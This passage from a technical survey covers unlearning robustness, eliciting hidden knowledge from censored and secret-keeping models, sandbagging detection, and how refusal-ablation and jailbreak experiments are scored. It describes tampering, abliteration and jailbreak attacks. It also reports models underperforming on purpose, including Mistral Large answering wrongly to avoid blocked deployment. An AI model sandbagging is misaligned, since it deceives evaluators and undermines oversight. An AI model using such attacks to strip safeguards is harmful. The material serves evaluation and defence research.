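Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to unlearn the dual-use biology covered by WMDP, using eight methods and saving eight versions of the model from each training run. They also included a public version from the developers of one method, for a total of 65.

Five of their 11 attacks changed only the prompt. Two of these used gradients to find strings of tokens, one searched for strings to which the model assigned a high probability, one had another model write the text, and one used a handwritten prompt. The other six were tampering attacks: an embedding attack, a latent perturbation, pruning (setting the least important weights to zero) and three kinds of fine-tuning, one of which used only unrelated Wikipedia text.

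The table gives accuracy on the biology questions for the best version from each method. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | Predict the forget texts badly | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | Push activations on forget texts off course | 26% | 34% | 57% |
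| RMU with latent adversarial training | The same, under latent perturbations | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | Make those activations resemble noise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | Imitate a model ignorant of the subject | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | Turn those activations at right angles to the originals | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | Withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% |
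| PB&J | Remove directions the forget texts depend on | 31% | 32% | 64% |

The best prompt attack raised accuracy by at most 14 points on any unlearned model. Tampering raised it by 31 to 47 points for every method except TAR. An evaluator who used only prompts would conclude that representation rerouting had removed almost all of the knowledge, even though tampering could recover 40 of the 44 points of accuracy lost to unlearning.

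TAR's resistance came at a high price, which the team's unlearning score makes visible:

$$S = \frac{\big[W(M) - W(M')\big] - \big[G(M) - G(M')\big]}{W(M) - W_{\text{guess}}}$$

$W$ is accuracy on the biology questions, $G$ is a weighted average of three tests of general ability, and $M$ and $M'$ are the original and unlearned models. Representation rerouting lowered $W$ by 0.44 and $G$ by only about 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered $W$ by 0.42 but also lowered $G$ by about 0.38, for a score of 0.09. Its models also often struggled to write fluently.

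Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps or fewer were enough to undo the unlearning, although their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. A single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology, which could hardly have taught the model the answers, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Some of the recovered accuracy may still be test-taking skill. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the same biology questions. An unlearned model could gain about 20 points just by returning to such shortcuts. But apart from TAR, the best tampering scores were between 57% and 71%, which is more than this shortcut can explain.

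### What a tampering test tells an evaluator

Che and colleagues also examined how well the result of one attack predicts the results of others. They recorded how much each attack raised the score of each version, then ran a principal component analysis that gave more weight to versions with high unlearning scores. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. If the 11 attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three components would have accounted for about 27%. A few well-chosen attacks may therefore provide most of the information that the full set would.

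The figure partly reflects the choice of attacks and models. The five prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so they are almost one attack repeated. The 65 versions also came from only a few training runs, and versions from the same run are likely to respond alike.

Embedding attacks, latent perturbations, pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text best predicted the effect of prompt attacks. Their success correlated with that of prompt attacks, even though none of the unlearning methods had trained against those prompts. The team used the results of four other attacks to predict a version's worst result under prompt attacks. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest improvement.

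Fine-tuning on biology text was less useful for prediction but gave a cautious estimate of the worst case. The better of two such attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The team then tested a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the defences' developers had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions, but only pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text still clearly predicted its success.

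An evaluator can therefore use a short fine-tuning run as a low-compute stress test, even for a model whose weights will stay private. If fine-tuning recovers little, prompts will probably recover little too. But high recovery from fine-tuning does not mean prompts will also recover a lot, since representation rerouting gave way to tampering but resisted all five prompt attacks. The five exceptions also show that the amount fine-tuning recovers is not a guaranteed upper limit on what prompts can recover. Every version came from the same original model, and when the team switched to another set of biology questions, most tampering results were only weakly predictive.

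### Models that never learned the facts

With TOFU, researchers can train a control model on every author except the forgotten ones. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such a control to evaluate 398 public unlearned models. While a model answers a question about a forgotten author, the audit checks whether part of the author's name is among the ten tokens that the middle and later layers support most strongly. A score of 0 matches the control, and a score of 1 matches the model before unlearning. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the unlearned models showed more access to the names than the control did.

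They then fine-tuned a selection of the models on some forgotten authors, tested them on others, and ran the same attack on the control. Subtracting the control's gains removes whatever the models learned from the attack itself. Models with higher audit scores recovered more knowledge (a correlation of 0.35) and needed fewer steps (−0.70). The correlation with the amount recovered was only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, so the audit is less informative about the models for which an evaluator would most need it. It also could not predict which individual facts would return.

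Some of the unlearning seems to have been genuine. Song and colleagues selected models in which a separate test, based on activation patching, indicated deep deletion. The attack recovered 2.5% of the forgotten answers from those trained with gradient difference and none from those trained with RMU. Where the test indicated shallow deletion, the attack recovered 80% and 69.5%, respectively. The answers were again invented facts added by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found easier to remove. Training a model directly to lower its audit score reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.55 but raised the share of answers recovered from 28.3% to 38.7%.

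For knowledge from pretraining, the equivalent control is a model whose developers filtered the subject out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters this way, using a keyword filter that removed 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, more than ten times what models protected after pretraining could withstand. This is roughly how a model should behave if it really lacks the knowledge, because the attacker has to teach the subject instead of uncovering it.

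Smaller experiments also found that unlearned models recover with less fine-tuning than filtered ones, but the size of the difference varied. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model unlearned with RMU returned to the prediction error of an unfiltered model within 50 fine-tuning steps, while a strictly filtered model took 350. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which compared models with 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as much text to recover as an RMU model, while one trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. Filtering may also leave traces of a subject behind. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing the subject during pretraining, in addition to filtering, more than doubled resistance to fine-tuning.

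In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, latent perturbation attacks raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The team suspects that the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests from the attacks. Similar gains in an unlearned model would be easy to mistake for recovered knowledge.

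## Bringing out concealed knowledge and hidden ability

A model can conceal knowledge without refusing, by denying that it has the answer, giving a false one, or doing badly on a test it could pass. In the toy model from the first section, safety training added 4 to the score for "Sorry", and undoing that addition restored "Ottawa". Suppose training instead adds 3 to the score for "Toronto", so the final vector is (4.5, 0, 3). The model now answers "Toronto" with a probability of about 81%. Setting the second number to 0 has no effect, because it is already 0.

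Proud and Fram combined the two mechanisms in their geography models, which they trained to refuse and, if someone removed the refusal, to name a wrong place. Removing the refusal is therefore not enough to get the truth from such a model.

### Models trained to keep a secret

To test whether a method uncovers hidden knowledge, researchers have to know what the model is hiding. They seldom know this about an ordinary model, since a wrong answer could be a mistake rather than concealment. Many therefore train a model to hide something they have chosen, and call the result a model organism, after the organisms biologists breed for experiments.

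In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to keep two kinds of secret. They trained the Taboo model, which plays a guessing game, on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it. They trained the User Gender model on 500 first-person questions on subjects such as health, with answers that always suited a woman or always suited a man. Both models were also trained on examples of keeping the secret when asked for it. A third model, based on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without disclosing it.

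The team checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, when asked to give hints about a word of its choice, the Taboo model should keep choosing the secret word. All three models did much better on such checks than the originals, and about as well as an original model with the secret written in its prompt.

Secret-keepers can make a method look better than it is. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave traces of that subject in a model's activations even on unrelated prompts, which makes the secret unusually easy to find. In an early draft of the study, reading the activations worked unrealistically well on the Taboo model for this reason. The team then mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat data, and the same methods largely stopped working when someone asked the model directly for its word. Secrets learned over long training may also be spread more widely through the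 network than those learned in one short round of fine-tuning.

### The logit lens and sparse features

The logit lens is a simple way to read an activation. A model normally multiplies only its final vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The logit lens does this at an earlier layer $l$, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x^{(l)})\big)$$

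Here $x^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at one token position, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output. Suppose the toy model's residual stream is (1, 0, 3) at a middle layer, and a later layer adds 4 to the second number. If we ignore the rescaling, the model's output gives "Sorry" a probability of about 71%, but the logit lens at the middle layer gives "Ottawa" about 84%.

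Cywiński and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation as a combination of features. Many features are active on almost any text, so the team ranked them with a score that favours rare ones:

$$s_f = \bar{a}_f \,\log(1/d_f)$$

Here $s_f$ is the score of feature $f$, $\bar{a}_f$ is its average activation over chosen positions in the prompt, and $d_f$ is the share of ordinary tokens on which it is active. A feature with an average activation of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores 5 × log 2, or about 3.5. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on 1% of tokens scores 2 × log 100, or about 9.2, so it ranks higher.

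A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, audited the Taboo and User Gender models. It received one question and answer, plus the tokens or features the method had selected, and made one guess at the secret. With ordinary questions, where the answer often contains clues, both methods usually helped the auditor. The same information from the original Gemma 2 did not help, so the useful information came from the secret-keeping training. Lists of tokens helped more than written descriptions of features, which tended to be too broad to identify one word.

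### Prefilling did better

Cywiński and colleagues then asked the models for their secrets directly. Prefilling, in which the team wrote an opening such as "My secret is" and let the model finish the sentence, worked best. It gave the auditor a success rate above 90% on the User Gender model and on the 70-billion-parameter model. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply also worked well. The logit lens and sparse features improved on the auditor's unaided guesses for these two models, but by less.

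The team's explanation is that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret. If the User Gender model replies that it has no information about its user, it may never compute the user's gender, so the activations would not contain it. Prefilling makes the model complete a sentence about the secret, which requires retrieving it. The comparison slightly favours prefilling, which produced a new response, while the internal methods had to work from activations during the refusal. Reading the activations during a prefilled reply might work better.

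On the Taboo model, no method worked well with direct questions. Fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word, which may be why prefilling worked better when the team also asked for the word in another language. Adding random noise to the activations was largely ineffective across the models. Its small gains came mostly from less coherent text that happened to contain clues, such as gendered emoji.

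In each of these tests, the auditor had a single response to work from. A person who had a long conversation with the Taboo model might guess its word from the hints alone, so the results don't show that special methods are necessary to uncover secrets like these.

### Models that developers trained to censor

Chinese developers train their open-weight models to censor certain political topics, so researchers can use these models to study concealment without having to create it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. These models often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or Falun Gong, but they occasionally give correct ones, so they evidently have at least some of the knowledge.

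The team generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, 10 for tuning the methods and 90 for testing them. To get reference answers, they asked GPT-4.1 mini each test question 20 times, split the answers into separate facts, and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model. This gave more than 1,500 facts.

Each method then produced ten answers per question. In the table, a fact counts as stated if the ten answers gave it correctly more often than they contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. The remaining facts did not come up in any answer.

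| Method | Qwen3-32B: stated | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: stated | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Abliteration | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| No chat template | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Few-shot prompting | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Honesty training | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
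| Prefilling the answer | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |

For abliteration, the team downloaded existing models with the refusal direction edited out. The steering vector came from pairs of identical statements, one preceded by an instruction to be accurate and the other by an instruction to be inaccurate. Few-shot prompting put 16 unrelated questions in the context, with truthful answers the model had written itself. Honesty training fine-tuned the model on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored topics.

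Besides leaving out the chat markers, sampling without a chat template gave the model a new character to play. The team wrote the prompt as a document that quotes a censored reply from a "Chinese AI" and then introduces the reply of an "Unbiased AI", which the model had to write. The method also produced longer texts, which have room for more facts, although length alone would not explain why it also reduced the number of contradicted facts.

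On Qwen3-32B, the two internal methods did about as well as the best prompting methods, with differences among the top four smaller than the margin of error. On the 8-billion-parameter model, however, abliteration recovered 42.5% of the facts and honesty training recovered 73.2%. None of the training data concerned the censored topics, so the extra facts must already have been in the model. Abliteration therefore left at least 30% of the reference facts hidden.

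Some of the gains from abliteration may come from fine-tuning rather than from removing the refusal direction. The people who made the abliterated models also fine-tuned them lightly to repair damage, and Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary chat data could itself make answers more truthful. Testing the abliterated models before this fine-tuning would separate the two effects.

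The two prompting methods also worked on much larger models. In DeepSeek-R1, for example, the share of facts stated rose from 26.1% to 86.7% without the template and to 92.0% with few-shot prompting.

### Why removing refusal does not make a model truthful

The refusal direction separates refused requests from answered ones, whether the answers are true or false, so it contains little information about truth. Erasing it may lead a model to answer questions on a subject it previously refused, but other parts of the network still determine the content of the answers.

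In the censorship test, the models gave few refusals even without any intervention. Qwen3-32B refused in 6.4% of its responses, while 36.6% contained at least one statement that contradicted a reference fact. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 17.6% and 45.4%. Abliteration brought refusals below 1% in both models, but the smaller one still contradicted 38.0% of the facts over its ten answers.

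Casademunt and colleagues selected the questions with the lowest scores. Their scoring gave a refusal 50 points out of 100 and a false answer close to 0, so this favoured questions that drew falsehoods. They expect that abliteration would easily have come first on questions that the models always refuse. Their result is therefore good evidence that abliteration doesn't reliably correct false answers, but weak evidence about how well it works on censorship in general.

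### Noise injection

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It worries evaluators because a developer could use it to make a model look safer than it is, and a model might also learn it without anyone intending it to. To study sandbagging, researchers either instruct a model to do badly or train a password-locked model, which performs well only when the prompt contains a password. They can then use the password to measure how much ability the model is hiding.

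Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a test that needs no examples of correct answers for training. It adds a small random number to each of the model's weights:

$$\theta' = \theta + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Noise should make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever is holding the score down before it disrupts the ability itself, and the score then rises. The team tried about 100 strengths with five random seeds and computed an improvement ratio:

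$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

Here $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score with it. Since $m$ is the best of many attempts, honest models also tend to have ratios slightly above 1.

Sandbagging models had higher ratios than honest ones in all 17 combinations of model and test with repeated measurements of prompted sandbagging. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Llama-3-8B had a ratio of 1.45 when told to do badly and 1.06 when told to do well. On a set of science questions, Phi-3-medium's ratio was 10.3 when told to do badly and 1.03 when told to do well.

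A high ratio can occur without any recovered ability. A model that deliberately gets four-option questions wrong can score far below the 25% it would get by guessing. If it scores 2.5% and noise makes its answers random, its score rises to 25% and the ratio is 10. This could partly explain the largest ratios on multiple-choice tests, but not those on mathematics problems, where the model has to write the answer itself. A password-locked DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters had a ratio of 5.0 on such problems.

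The team also tested Mistral Large, a much bigger model, without telling it to underperform. While looking for the test, the model found a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 mathematics problems, and its written reasoning often cited the note as a reason to answer wrongly. Two versions with added noise solved all 30 problems and did not mention the incentive. They were the best of many attempts, but random damage alone would be unlikely to produce a perfect score.

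### An audit in which the method failed

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested detection methods against people trying to defeat them. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models and another tried to identify which ones were sandbagging. Two were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is larger than most models studied in this field. The other three were not sandbagging, but the first team could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

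The auditors classified one of the five models correctly at first, and two after they could train the models. They would have got three right by calling every model harmless. One sandbagger had learned to imitate the answer probabilities of a weaker model, and its transcripts looked entirely normal. Probes trained to detect deception from the activations reacted to this model, but also to the harmless model with the double negatives, and the auditors did not trust the probes.

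Taylor and colleagues tried noise injection only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was not. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped so heavily that an auditor could not have confidently classified an individual model. In models that the team had only instructed to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2. Noise may disrupt sandbagging more effectively when it comes from an instruction than when it has been trained into the weights.

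Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not recover hidden ability either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on the other tests generally went down. Some earlier studies did recover hidden ability this way, but they often used training data much more similar to the test.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task was far more effective, and raised both sandbaggers to at least the level they reached with the password. However, it also raised the scores of some harmless models, by 10 percentage points in two cases, which makes it less useful as proof of sandbagging. The method is still useful to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because it also brings out ability that a model was failing to show for innocent reasons.

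### Noise against simpler methods

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares noise injection with other ways of raising a sandbagging model's score. The table gives MMLU accuracy for three models the team prompted to underperform.

| Method | Mistral 24B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
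| None | 24.3% | 27.3% | 47.3% |
| Noise injection | 33.0% | 56.5% | 45.9% |
| Prefilling | 30.8% | 67.8% | 42.3% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 15.6% | 73.0% | 51.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.1% | 63.6% | 62.4% |
| Trained changes to selected attention heads | 71.4% | 70.3% | 63.7% |

Noise raised the score a lot on Qwen3-32B, though less than prefilling or examples did, and lowered it slightly on GPT-OSS-20B. No simple method worked on all three models. On Mistral, the five examples lowered the score.

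The difference was much clearer on two password-locked Mistral models, where noise gave about 15.6% accuracy, while prefilling and five examples gave between 50% and 58%. This may be compatible with the high ratios that Tice and colleagues reported for a locked Mistral model. For example, a rise from 5% to 15.6% would be a ratio of 3.1, although the model would still get most questions wrong.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two circuit-broken models. Developers make such a model by locking it with a password, then retraining it so that its activations move away from their original values whenever the password is missing. Noise recovered essentially nothing from either model. Prefilling reached 60.8% on one but only 25.4% on the other.

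The last row of the table is the team's own method, which uses the model's internals to decide where to intervene. The team measured how strongly the outputs of attention heads varied together when the model answered honestly and when it was sandbagging. Heads whose outputs normally varied together became less connected during sandbagging. The team selected the heads that had lost the most connections, set their outputs to zero, and then trained a small adjustment to each one on correct demonstrations.

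On all three models, it averaged higher than noise injection or full fine-tuning, and its results varied less between runs than those of full fine-tuning. On Qwen3-32B, however, putting five examples in the prompt worked better. Most of its effect seems to come from the demonstrations. Switching off the same heads without training, combined with prefilling or examples, raised the scores of the locked and circuit-broken models by at most 1.4 points over prefilling or examples alone.

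### Restoring the honest activation

One internal method has worked very well on smaller models. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, made sandbagging versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B through prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking. They computed the difference between a model's mean activations when it was honest and when it was locked, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction $v$. While the model was locked, they then changed the activation $h$ at one layer:

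$$h' = h + \big(t^{\star} - h^{\top}v\big)\,v$$

The number $t^{\star}$ is the average component along $v$ in honest runs. For example, if $v$ is (0.6, 0.8, 0), $t^{\star}$ is 5 and the locked activation is (0, 0, 2), the result is (3, 4, 2). Directional ablation would leave this activation unchanged, because its component along $v$ is already 0. The edit adds the signal that normally accompanies an honest answer, which the locked model lacks.

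Excluding the circuit-broken models, the edit succeeded in 28 of 33 cases, meaning it closed at least 70% of the gap between locked and honest accuracy. The median recovery was 96%.

How well the edit works depends on the layer where it is applied. In the team's account, early layers write a signal to sandbag into the residual stream, and a later layer reads the signal and selects an answer. If the edit comes too early, a later layer can write the signal again. An edit that comes too late has no effect on the wrong answer the model has already selected, because that choice is stored in other directions. The layer that wrote the strongest signal was a good predictor of where the edit worked best, with a correlation of 0.84. In 11 of the 33 cases, editing every layer in the range they searched was less effective than editing only the best one.

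The edit failed on all 15 circuit-broken models. In these models, many layers change the whole activation at once, and no single direction separates the locked state from the honest one.

The main obstacle for an evaluator is that the method copies activations from honest runs. It therefore works only if the evaluator can already make the model answer honestly, in which case they have little need for it. The questions were also all multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers, and answering these is much simpler than writing a truthful account of a historical event.

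### Why simple methods often do as well or better

Whether a model conceals what it was trained to hide often depends on the format of the prompt. Tan and colleagues stored the attention keys and values that a password produces and inserted them into runs without the password. This restored full accuracy, even in the circuit-broken models. Values from a wrong password worked just as well if it had the same delimiters. They also prove that inserting the stored values is equivalent to including the password in the prompt, so typing the wrong password should have the same effect. The models had apparently learned to respond to something that looked like a password, and an evaluator who guessed the format could have unlocked them without changing the activations.

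Censorship seems to have a similar weakness. In tests on Qwen3, filling the context with ordinary, unrelated conversations also made answers noticeably more honest, so the truthfulness of the examples was not the main reason few-shot prompting worked. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the models may partly lose their censorship training in multi-turn conversations.

Simple methods also let the model retrieve and express the knowledge itself. An internal method must first find the right layer, position and direction, and a person or another model may then have to interpret the result. When censored models were asked to judge their own answers, presented as another model's, Qwen3-32B separated true from false answers with 86.3% accuracy and the 8-billion-parameter model with 83.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe on the activations reached 71.3% and 82.7% respectively, although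 it took less compute to run. A single example from *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about another model's activations, is consistent with these results. In that example, follow-up questions worked about as well as the activations for finding errors in a description of a film.

The simple methods are not dependable either. Having the model write the user's message worked well on the User Gender model but reduced the share of facts that Qwen3-32B stated from 68.8% to 53.6%. Follow-up questions can fail too. When the researchers asked the 8-billion-parameter model whether its last response contained errors, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

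Activations may be more useful for deciding which models and tasks to investigate. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that activations alone made a sandbagging Gemma 2 model stand out strongly on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Its wrong answers would have looked much like a weak model's, so an evaluator would normally have had to read many of them to suspect anything.

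## How the experiments are set up and scored

Two teams each ablated one direction in Llama-2 7B and measured success rates of 0% and 70.7%, but they used different system prompts and different judge models. A success rate is hard to interpret without the details of the whole procedure.

### The claim and the attacker

An experiment that removes a refusal direction can support several claims, and "the model refuses less" is the weakest of them. Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, set out which results allow which claims:

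| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Refusals fall, but task success does not change | Refusals fell, and nothing more |
| Refusals fall, task success rises and general ability holds | The model became more useful for the task |
| Refusals fall and general ability falls | Refusal and ability may be entangled |
| Refusals fall and compliance with harmful requests rises | The change made misuse easier |
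| Removing a random direction does as much | None about this particular direction |

The claim also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences against abliteration, assumes an attacker with the weights, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and unlimited computing time. The attacker chooses the layer and strength of the edit. The defender trains the model once, before release, and never sees the attacker's prompts. The main tests leave out harmful fine-tuning, so their results don't apply to an attacker who would use it.

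### The model and the prompts

A report should name the exact model version, because base and chat models fail in different ways. Hossain and colleagues read ten replies to harmful requests from the base version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In nine, the model continued the request instead of answering it, which is little evidence about safety. The chat template also matters, and the same team treated it as a setting an attacker could tune. System prompts can matter even more, as the weight edit of Llama-2 showed.

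The experiment needs separate prompts for estimating the direction, choosing the layer and other settings, and measuring the result. If the same prompts are used for tuning and testing, some of the measured success is luck that won't carry over to new requests. Brugere and colleagues kept their estimation prompts apart from their test requests, but used 40 of the test requests to choose the layer for several attacks. This favours the attacker, so it probably makes the defences look slightly weaker than they are. In a paper that proposes an attack, reusing test requests this way would exaggerate the attack's success.

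Experimenters have to run the untouched model on the same test requests under the same conditions, including the same number of attempts. Otherwise, they credit the attack with answers that the model would have given anyway.

### Random directions and repeated runs

Removing any direction changes a model a little, so researchers also remove a random one as a control. Isaac and Gervais did this on three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They scored the models on authorised security work, such as repairing vulnerable code, and counted how often the models complied with requests for misuse.

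| Direction removed | Score on security tasks | Compliance with misuse requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 10% |
| Random | 0.47 | 10% |
| Harmless (a second control) | 0.44 | 13% |
| Refusal, from topic-matched prompts | 0.43 | 30% |
| Refusal, from the usual prompts | 0.50 | 47% |

The random direction left compliance unchanged, which is good evidence that the rise to 47% was specific to refusal. The gain on security tasks is much less convincing, since it was only 0.04 and the random direction produced about a quarter of it. The misuse sample was also small, with ten requests per model, so 47% is 14 out of 30.

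A random direction is a weak control for refusal ablation because a typical activation has almost no component along it, so ablating it hardly changes the activation. A stricter control would make a random change of the same size as the one refusal ablation makes.

Results also vary between runs. Brugere and colleagues trained each defence with three random seeds and ran several of the attacks with three seeds against each trained copy, giving nine results for each of those attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, one defence averaged 0.42 on the study's overall scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.20, so a single run could have made it look very effective or ineffective.

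The number of test requests also limits precision. With 50 requests, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If a model refuses none of ten requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 26%.

### Why the harmless comparison prompts matter

A difference in means depends on the harmless prompts as much as on the harmful ones. If the harmful prompts are about hacking and the harmless ones are about cooking, the difference includes the change of topic as well as the refusal signal. Using harmless prompts on the same topics should cancel the topic difference and give a cleaner direction.

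In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (March 2026), Petrov tested whether refusal is easier to remove when harmful prompts are compared with harmless ones on the same subjects, and found that this worked worse than using general instructions. The study, on Qwen 3.5 2B, compared 481 harmful prompts in nine categories, such as fraud and hacking, with either handwritten harmless prompts on the same subjects or 400 general instructions. Petrov then edited one layer at a time, at five strengths, and tested each edit on ten harmful prompts. With the general instructions, edits at six different layers stopped all ten refusals, while with the matched prompts the model still refused at least nine of the ten after every edit.

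Petrov argues that matching left a difference only about a tenth as long, too short for the edit to have an effect. This is doubtful if the software followed the usual method, which scales every direction to length 1 before editing the weights. A short difference could still cause trouble, because the same noise changes its direction more. Adding noise of (0, 0, 0.5) turns a difference of (3, 4, 0) by about 6 degrees and one of (0.3, 0.4, 0) by 45 degrees.

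Other results do not support a general rule against matching. Isaac and Gervais's topic-matched direction raised compliance, though less than the usual direction did, and Itai and colleagues found that matched pairs gave stronger directions in Qwen3-4B. Petrov's general instructions were also partly related to the harmful prompts, since a classifier found 859 matches between the 400 instructions and the harmful categories. Petrov's study covers only one small model with an unusual architecture, but it shows that the choice of harmless prompts can determine whether an experiment works. A failed ablation with one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model has no usable refusal direction.

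### Refusal keywords, classifiers and StrongREJECT

Suppose that, of a model's 100 responses after an attack, 10 contain a refusal phrase, 60 answer the request, 20 are incoherent and 10 are evasive. A keyword search for refusal phrases would give a success rate of 90%, while reading the responses would give 60%.

A harm classifier is a model trained to label answers as harmful or safe. It can notice that an incoherent answer contains nothing harmful, but it may also react to alarming words in a useless one. StrongREJECT instead has a language model judge three things separately: whether the answer refuses ($r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise), how specific it is ($s$, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is ($c$, from 1 to 5). The score is:

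$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

On StrongREJECT, a refusal scores 0 and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. If the 60 real answers in the example are rated 4 for both specificity and convincingness, the 10 evasive ones 2 and the 20 incoherent ones 1, their scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The average over all 100 answers is 0.475. This average is not the percentage of successful attacks, but researchers can calculate that percentage by counting the answers that score above 0.5, which gives 60% here.

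*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make it less capable. Counting every non-refusal as a success hides that loss, which is a reason to grade the quality of responses as well as the model's willingness to give them.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the scoring method can matter. They ran eight prompt-based attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests per model, and scored the results in three ways.

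| Attack | No refusal phrase | Harm classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranked first when scored by keyword search and last when scored with the StrongREJECT instructions. The team read Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, so the keyword search was clearly wrong about those. The other disagreements are harder to settle because the team had no human labels for the full set. The classifier scored some attacks lower than StrongREJECT did and others higher. Part of that difference may arise because the classifier scored an answer that a separate model had selected.

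Whether a keyword list or a judge model detects refusals more accurately can depend on how the tested model tends to reply. Brugere and colleagues compared a list of 23 refusal phrases with a judge model, then read every reply on which the two disagreed. For a model with their own defence, the judge was wrong in 41 of 54 disagreements, mostly because it labelled harmful answers as refusals. For a model with a rival defence called ART, the keyword list was wrong in 173 of 180. That model usually replied that it did not understand the request but was happy to help, which contains neither a refusal phrase nor an answer.

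### How well judges agree with people

HarmBench and JailbreakBench each provide a set of harmful requests and a way to score the answers. HarmBench's full test set has 400 requests, but studies often use only some of them, such as the 159 that Arditi and colleagues chose, so two "HarmBench" results may cover different requests. HarmBench's judge is a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to decide whether an answer is an instance of the requested behaviour. JailbreakBench uses a general-purpose language model prompted to give a single yes-or-no verdict.

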